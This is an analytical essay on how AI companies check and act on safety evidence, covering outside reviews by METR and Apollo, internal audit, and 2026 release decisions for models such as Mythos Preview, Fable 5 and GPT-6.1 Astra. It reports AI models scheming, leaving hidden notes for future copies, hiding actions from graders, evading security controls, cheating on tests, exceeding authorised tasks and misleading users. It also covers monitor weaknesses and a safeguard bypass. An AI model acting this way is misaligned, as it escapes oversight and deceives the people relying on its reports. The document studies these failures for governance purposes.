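In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a post imagining a company that catches its AI clearly trying to escape its control. He doubted that the discovery would make the company slow down or stop using the model, though many people in AI safety expected it to. By then, he reasoned, the AI would be doing valuable work and competitors would be close behind. Sceptics inside the company could describe the attempt as a quirk of training or an imitation of science fiction, and treat it as one more bug to fix.

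Some people who discussed the argument thought that catching an AI in the act would be warning enough. Others worried that a company that catches every attempt early might never become alarmed enough to act. An AI that escaped and did visible damage would frighten more people, including people outside the company. One reply is that it would be odd if the best way to gather evidence of danger were to avoid looking for it, and that the extra alarm would have to outweigh the harm that caused it.

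When a monitor stops a model's escape attempt, executives may conclude that the monitor works and the model is therefore safe to use. Research on near misses, in which a possible disaster was avoided, gives this worry some support. To prevent that conclusion, the safety team would have to show how close the attempt came to succeeding and how many others the monitor might have missed.

OpenAI's responses in 2026 went against the stronger form of Shlegeris's pessimism. The company stopped using its long-running model after finding that the model had deliberately worked around security controls. It also paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident. Each pause covered more of the company's work than the one before. If near misses had made people complacent, they would have reacted less each time.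 However, the models were also becoming more capable and the incidents more public, so repeated warnings may not be why the pauses grew.

His prediction was more accurate about what happened next. OpenAI treated the behaviour of its long-running model as an engineering problem, improved the training and monitoring, and restored staff access. It also resumed its other work and kept releasing new models. None of the incidents led it to abandon a line of models. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a company that finds and fixes a fault has responded to the evidence.

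The 2026 incidents are also weaker evidence than the discovery Shlegeris described. The long-running model broke rules while trying to finish its tasks. It published a result because it was following the benchmark's instructions, and it sought other systems' solutions to a problem it had been told to solve. An executive can reasonably expect better training to help with an AI that is too persistent. But an AI that acted against its developers for reasons of its own might behave well during a replay to get its access back. OpenAI relied on replays to decide when to resume, so its method would work least well in the case Shlegeris described.

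## Having the evidence checked by people who do not own the launch

Before OpenAI decided to restore access to its long-running model, its own staff chose the situations to replay, ran the replays and graded the failures. They may have done this well, but a team that has spent weeks building a fix wants it to work, and an executive who wants the model back has little reason to question the test. Someone with no stake in the result is more likely to ask whether the replays were too easy.

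An independent checker can catch honest mistakes, and people who write reports are less likely to leave out bad results if they expect someone to ask for them. The decision-maker also gets a second opinion, which helps most when the first is in doubt. In the earlier example, the chief executive suspected the safety team of raising alarms whatever its test found, so an alarm raised the estimated danger to only 3.2%, short of the 5% needed to stop the release. If a checker read the logs behind every alarm and rejected 80% of those the test did not support, an alarm that passed the check would raise the estimate to about 8%, and the release would stop. Even if the checker rejected only half of the unsupported alarms, an alarm that passed would raise the estimate to just over 5%.

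The checker in this example knows nothing about the model that the safety team doesn't know, so the whole benefit comes from the chief executive's trust in the checker. Several things affect that trust. A reviewer who depends on the company for income has a reason to please it, and even one with no money at stake may see only what the company chooses to show. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish can warn the executives but perhaps no one else, and one who finishes after the launch cannot stop it. Employees usually have the best access but the least financial independence, while outsiders tend to have more independence but less access.

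### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that reviews the company's own arguments about the safety of its models. In 2025 the team reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, contributes to a later catastrophe. The report was published alongside the team's review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

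Anthropic (2025) called the two reviews a pilot for a possible future accountability process. Its policy did not yet require such a report because the company had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. The reviewers could therefore practise while no launch depended on their conclusions. This was a sensible way to start, but it provides little evidence of how the company would treat an internal review that threatened a launch.

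In April 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff were already using heavily. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the team and technical employees more broadly could read the passages it had cut from the public version, and Anthropic would ask reviewers whether the cuts were justified. The company also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

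Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tested a monitoring system by attacking only one key component of it. An executive who relied on the earlier wording could have thought that the monitor had passed a much broader test. Internal reviewers are well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they can ask the people who ran the test.

The weakness of internal reviewers is that they work for the company. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in it, a condition its own employees cannot meet. Sharing risk reports more widely among staff may compensate for some of this. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share each final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. It had previously promised all of those staff the unredacted report, but said that some of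 the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The unredacted report should still reach far more people than one team, and any of them might notice a claim that contradicts their own work.

### A proposal for internal audit

Stress-testers examine an argument about a model, but someone also has to check whether the company's procedures work as its executives believe. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose giving this job to internal auditors, who are standard at listed companies and financial firms. These auditors check an organisation's controls and report directly to the board. The chief audit executive, who leads them, proposes a plan of what to examine, and the board approves it.

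The proposal covers the model itself, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions:

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the danger tests reflect the model's real behaviour? | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do logs and monitors catch misuse in practice? | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
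| Governance | Do release gates, escalation and override rules work? | Slowly | Low | Low |

Most outside checks at AI companies belong in the first row, and Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that they extend to the other two. But some of the failures already described involved systems or governance. Even an auditor without rare expertise in AI safety might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the model that later broke into Hugging Face. Such an auditor could also have found out, after the GPT-4o launch, whether the Model Behavior team's discussion of sycophancy reached the people who approved the update.

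Audit would also help boards use the powers they already have. A board that can reverse a release, as OpenAI's can, must first learn that something is wrong, and it gets much of its information from the executives it oversees. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may encourage companies to find another source. It requires signatories, which include many leading developers, to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company is managing systemic risk properly. The code doesn't specify whether internal auditors should do this.

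The proposal has several practical limits. Auditors do better work when they can inspect code, logs and test results, but each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. Frequent audits interrupt the teams they examine, while an annual audit could miss several launches, since major models come out roughly every 110 days. The paper also cites Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists, who would each see only the information they need.

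The case for internal auditors rests mainly on the experience of other industries. Many of the banks that failed in 2008 had internal auditors, so having them guarantees little. The strongest argument for trying them at an AI company is that checking governance takes little effort. An auditor can establish in a few days whether a warning reached the person who signed the approval, and that finding remains valid after the next model is released.

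### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

Outside testers rarely tell a company plainly not to deploy a model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did so in 2025 after examining an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version internally or externally. According to the model's system card, the snapshot had tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

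Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. The snapshot was much too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts, and in many of the tests Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic worked on the fault and released a later version in May. The system card does not include an Apollo assessment of that version.

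Anthropic did not release the snapshot Apollo had warned about. The company wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, so it might have fixed the problem without Apollo's warning. Apollo's advice still had some value as confirmation, and because Anthropic published it, outsiders could ask what had changed since.

One outside group, METR, followed up when it began reviewing the sabotage report that summer. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots and what the company had done about it, and Anthropic replied with evidence.

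### METR's review of the first sabotage report

METR started its official review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20, 2025, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued mainly that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

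METR's main objection concerned what the model might do without visible reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Anthropic's staff and automated monitors check it for signs of bad intent. METR thought that training could teach a model simple deceptive habits that it never needed to write down. A model might also learn to recognise tests without writing that down, and behave well only during them. In either case, a clean chain of thought would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR considered this unlikely to create a significant risk with Opus 4, largely because the model's abilities were so limited.

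METR also found a gap in the argument about particular routes to sabotage. Anthropic had rated how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models, but had not explained how it arrived at those ratings. The complexity required depends on the company's precautions, and METR noted that without any, even current models might succeed.

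The review's clearest effect was that Anthropic revised parts of its report after a follow-up question from METR. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about training pressure that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions. Such pressure may teach the model to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked further and found that it might not have been negligible.

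Anthropic's staff already had the means to find the error, but they investigated only after an outsider pressed for more than a short answer. METR did not find the error itself and could not have done so from the documents it had at the start. Over the whole review, METR's list shrank from six significant issues to three and from 17 minor ones to nine, partly because Anthropic rewrote the passages concerned. The conclusion about the level of risk did not change.

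METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, to check whether their accounts matched. It had completed only one interview when it published, though it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Under these conditions, a company trying to mislead METR would probably have succeeded, so the review is better evidence against honest mistakes than against dishonesty.

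### A survey of 16 employees

In 2026 METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6, one about sabotage and the other about the danger of a model automating scientific research. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to hide bad goals successfully from the company's tests. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

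Both of Anthropic's arguments relied on a survey of 16 employees. The company had used automated tests to show that its models could not replace an entry-level researcher, but the models now passed most of these tests. So it asked the employees whether Opus 4.6 could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

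METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when their employer questions them about an alarming one. Anthropic had followed up only with the staff who gave alarming answers, not with those who gave reassuring ones. In its March review, METR nevertheless accepted that all five of them had changed their minds. It corrected this in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and METR had at first repeated the mistake. METR found out only because it returned to the same survey for a second review and asked to see more. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

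The questions had problems too. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. That range is too wide to show whether the danger is above or below a tipping point such as the 5% in the worked example. Employees also learned from the survey's title and opening words that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. A heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for less than 1% or the freedom to give any percentage.

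METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. But research could still speed up enough to be dangerous if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

In its summary of the review as first written, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had reported since the model's release that it was automating any key field of research. METR (2026) had relied on similar evidence in March, when it wrote of the sabotage report that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

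This kind of reassurance comes from having launched the model, so an executive deciding whether to launch cannot have it. METR's agreement therefore supports the original decision less than it appears to. It is evidence that the release went well, but METR thought Anthropic's written case for expecting this had serious weaknesses. The same reasoning could fail at the next launch with a more capable model, and the reviewer would again have to wait for public use to find out.

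Anthropic revised the sabotage report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues as a result. METR also recommended that the company monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. This change would reduce the danger itself, whereas most of the revisions improved the argument that the danger was low. In April Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, though it did not credit METR's advice.

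### Permission to publish

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review because the original wording would have revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. The second review appeared without redactions. An unused veto may still matter, because a reviewer considering a harsh verdict knows that the public might never read it. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what had happened to the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

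METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only confidential details. It obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. Even so, METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Reviewers who can publish freely still need useful information, and the companies decide how much to provide.

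### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has written some of these lessons into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, outside reviewers must comment on whether a risk report contains enough information and sound reasoning, where they disagree with it, and how the company could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

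The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. The company has changed the first condition since February. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Redactions count as significant if an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this second condition.

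This leaves a weakness in the first condition, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. METR's strongest criticism in 2026 was of the evidence behind a closely related judgement. If Anthropic again relied on a poor survey and underestimated a model, the policy would not require it to bring in outsiders who might notice the error.

The Trust can avoid this problem by requesting an outside review of all or part of any risk report. It gained this power in version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). The same version let the Trust approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic still selects them, and it must look for people with relevant expertise and reasons to be candid. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships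 with anyone who works there. The policy also warns against reviewers who depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. This standard is lenient, because an organisation could earn most of its income from AI companies and still meet it.

The Trust's approval matters because a company that chose its own reviewer could pick one known to be lenient. But the Trust has to be willing to use its powers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust did not request an outside review of the August 2026 report. thezvi would have requested one by the next report at the latest.

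The timing of a review also limits what it can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve a risk report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers get the report within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. Even then, a launch does not have to wait for a review, because Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every new model.

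### How much time checkers get

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to GPT-4o's first release in May 2024. In July of that year, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet its launch date, despite objections from staff. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

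Both sides could be right, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but automation does less to help a person think of an attack that nobody has tried. Part of METR's review time was taken up by exchanges that no one could automate, such as asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Its three reviews of Anthropic's arguments took 69, 29 and 63 days from their official start to publication. A company that releases a major model about every 110 days would be waiting for more than a quarter of each cycle if it waited even 30 days for each review.

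Anthropic's own staff have had trouble meeting testing deadlines. The company's first policy required them to test models every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that one round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The longer interval gave testers more time for each round, but it also let models improve for longer between rounds.

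Outside testers can also gain time by starting earlier, but the snapshot they test may differ from the model the company releases. Apollo's experience suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the same testers a few days before launch to repeat their most worrying tests on the final version. They could then check for themselves whether the company had fixed the fault.

How long a check takes also matters less if the company acts cautiously in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra. During an outside review, a company could similarly limit a new model to selected customers and decide on wider access once the reviewers had finished. The reviewers would then have some of the evidence from real use that METR found so helpful, and their verdict could still affect the company's decision.

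## Choosing between release, restriction, delay and cancellation

A company can act on risk evidence without cancelling a launch, for example by giving a new model only to selected customers while outside reviewers finish their work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed who could use a model or what it would do for them, but still released some version of it to customers. An adviser who proposes one of these smaller steps needs to know whether it would deal with the danger.

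### Six responses and their costs

The table lists the main responses roughly in order of commercial cost, starting with the cheapest.

| Response | Main cost to the company | Finding it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | Engineering time, and harmless requests that the filter blocks | People could misuse the model, but filters and monitoring catch most attempts | Attackers find a way round them |
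| Withheld capabilities | Customers who need the missing ability | The danger lies in a field that most customers can do without | Harmful and legitimate requests look alike |
| Selected users | Most of the model's sales | The model is dangerous in the wrong hands and useful to known defenders | A partner leaks access, or the model misbehaves on a partner's systems |
| Delay | Sales, and customers who go to a rival | Staff know how to repair a fault, or need to finish a test | Nobody uses the time |
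| Pause of internal use | Staff lose a tool, and later models may slip | The model breaks rules while working for the company's own staff | The pause covers one use and leaves similar ones running |
| Cancellation | The work that went into that version | Safeguards cannot contain the fault and staff cannot soon repair it | The company builds the next version without finding the cause |

Which option hurts a lab most varies from case to case. A filter that interrupts ordinary programming may drive away more customers than a week's delay. OpenAI could pause its long-running model with fairly little disruption because only a limited group of staff used it. Anthropic's staff relied on Claude Mythos Preview for coding, generating data and other work, so pausing that model would probably have slowed the company's next models too.

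The choice also depends on how good the safeguards are. In the worked example, a company that bears the full loss and releases a model to everyone after an alarm gains 50 and expects to lose 140. Suppose a release to selected users would bring in a fifth of the benefit, 10, and carry a twentieth of the expected loss, 7. The company would expect a net gain of 3, slightly better than holding the model back. It could instead release the model to everyone with a filter that costs 5. The company would then expect a net loss of 25 if the filter removes half the risk, or a net gain of 17 if it removes 80%. The wide release is better than the restricted one if the filter removes more than 70% of the risk.

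If the company has to build the 80% filter first and each month of delay costs 5, it should be willing to wait almost three months for the filter rather than permanently limit access to selected users. The estimated danger is the same throughout this example, so a company can restrict one model in the spring and release an equally dangerous one in the summer without changing its assessment of the danger.

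### Claude Mythos Preview

While Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be unusually capable. The company was worried enough to keep the first early version from wide internal use for 24 hours while staff checked whether it might damage the company's systems. This was Anthropic's first such review. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026.

A one-day delay is short enough for a company to require for every model, but it limits what reviewers can find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an episode in training in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how to hide its actions from the system grading it, but left this out of its written notes. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. It also found some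 problems in its safety processes only after staff had used the model.

In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders repair software but also help attackers break into it, which is largely why Anthropic decided against general release. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The project's terms allowed participants to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

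thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, because it did not know how people would use a system that could produce so much text. Anthropic had much firmer evidence, since its testers had watched Mythos Preview break into widely used software.

Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction, as the company stated in the system card. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk in all these areas to be low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy had no threshold for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model from the public.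 The decision is therefore good evidence that a lab may restrict a release because of a finding even when no rule requires it. But an adviser who wants the same restriction on a later model cannot claim that the policy requires it.

The restriction did less to reduce the risk that the model would cause harm on its own, because most of its autonomous use was inside Anthropic, where it continued. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. Staff used the model more autonomously than earlier ones, and it was better at working around restrictions, so a rare lapse could do more damage.

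The choice of partners may have made this problem worse. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* points out that the companies best placed to repair the internet's software are also close to the worst recipients of a model that might misbehave. Limiting a model to trusted users protects against deliberate misuse, but it does not stop the model from damaging the systems they give it access to.

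The post mainly objects that Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview's risks too late. Anthropic's policy required it to publish such a discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It did so on April 7, but many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic apparently counted the April 7 release as a public deployment even though most people could not use the model, so the post argues that the partners' earlier access should have counted too.

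Anthropic also had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks. According to the post, it is unclear whether Anthropic missed this deadline, because the policy did not specify when the company had to make that determination or how large a risk had to be to count as "significant".

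The complaint about the partners is stronger, though Anthropic could reply that their early access was a trial. The author thinks the details matter little in themselves, but worries about a company that cannot follow its own checklist. The details also show a gap in the rules that other companies could have too. Anthropic's written rules covered public deployment and internal use, and early access for a few large companies did not clearly fit either category. Under rules like these, a company can give a risky model to outsiders before it has to explain the risks publicly.

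That explanation might have been useful sooner. In the post, an analysis by another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, quotes the company as admitting that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. If the quotation is accurate, the 24-hour review had reassured Anthropic more than it should have.

### Releasing Fable 5 with added safeguards

When Anthropic first presented its Mythos models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with the same weights. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners.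 Fable 5 was therefore a successor to Mythos Preview rather than Mythos Preview with filters added.

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview. It scored modestly higher on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones.

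Anthropic could release Fable 5 because it had better safeguards. Classifiers screen for requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or speed up frontier AI development. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, which was already public. Most customers get the new model's other abilities, and vetted defenders can still use its full hacking skill.

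Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this caused real problems with customers.

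Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. The release therefore depended on Anthropic noticing attacks and repairing the safeguards quickly. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public (Fortune, 2026), so safety evidence was not the only consideration.

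### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), citing the Centre for Strategic and International Studies, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and that foreign users would need an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

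The department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that other companies had also warned the department.

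Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It then tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

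If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and suspending the model was disproportionate. Anthropic ran the tests itself while its newest public model was offline, so it had a strong interest in the result. It reports that government researchers also tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government's side is harder to assess because its letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern.

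Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by Engadget, Lutnick wrote in his letter that he lifted them because Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks in the models.

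The repair was an extra safeguard, the cheapest response in the table. But Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales while it dealt with an order it could not apply to foreign users alone. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same month and agreed to a government request to limit it to a small group of trusted partners at first. That restriction cost OpenAI some early sales, but OpenAI did not have to take a product away from existing users.

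Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would measure how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low for added ability, so Anthropic benefits from such a scale. But if companies and officials agreed on one beforehand, they could argue about a bypass's score instead of whether any successful bypass justifies a recall.

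### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

The new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task a user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported its actions. It sometimes carried on without asking, and used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also misled users about what it had done.

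Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the cancelled model nonetheless wrote better, handled complex jobs more independently and showed less "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task gets hard. A model that pushes through more obstacles will finish more work, but some of those obstacles are restrictions people set on purpose. The improvement and the fault may therefore have had the same cause, which would make it hard to fix the fault without losing the improvement.

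GPT-6 Astra was a demanding comparison, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had introduced it that month as the company's most aligned model. OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was slightly worse than a very well-behaved model or bad enough that any company would have held it back. The fault concerned the model's behaviour, and the press accounts do not connect it to any of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework.

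Less disruptive measures would not have dealt with the problem well. If the lab had limited release to selected customers, they would still have needed a truthful account of what the model had done with their files. Filtering dangerous requests would not have helped either, because the model could exceed its authority on an ordinary request. Monitoring might have stopped some unauthorised actions, but users would still have had to work out which of the model's reports to believe.

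OpenAI also lost less by cancelling than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers missed an improvement but kept the service they relied on. OpenAI also kept much of its investment in the cancelled version, because it planned to use the same base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, for later versions of GPT-6. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company would look for the root cause of the problems and use more reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour.

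OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI had said its decision on GPT-6.1 was separate from the training pause.

The new model was more dangerous by at least one of OpenAI's measures. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity also reports that it reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

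Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity reports how GPT-6.2 did on the two evaluations that had stopped GPT-6.1's release, or whether it uses the same base model. Without those results, it is unclear whether OpenAI fixed the fault. For customers waiting for the next Astra, the cancellation amounted to a delay of two to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released.

### Does restriction only postpone the danger?

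Mythos Preview's hacking skill was rare only briefly. OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, less than five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. A sceptical executive could conclude that restricting a model reduces sales and achieves little, because rivals will soon offer the same abilities, perhaps with weaker safeguards. NDTV Profit reports a similar argument from critics of the Fable 5 suspension, who complained that it gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time to catch up.

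A delay can be very useful if someone uses it to reduce the harm. Software makers can repair flaws before attackers find them, and the commentator kenhuangus reports that maintainers have patched long-standing critical flaws that Mythos found in the operating systems OpenBSD and Linux. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the patches. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale. SecurityBrief UK describes an example in which helping an attacker find a flaw before its public disclosure would be a major gain, but helping with the same flaw now would add nothing, because scanners and existing models can already find it.

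How much a delay achieves depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose attackers will have a similar model in six months whatever the company does. If defenders with early access repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired about 47% by then. If they repair only 2% a month, they will have repaired about 11%, and the company will have given up the same sales.

People also have to install the patches. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that updates its computers once a month may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before. Giving defenders early access helps such a hospital only if someone also helps it update faster.

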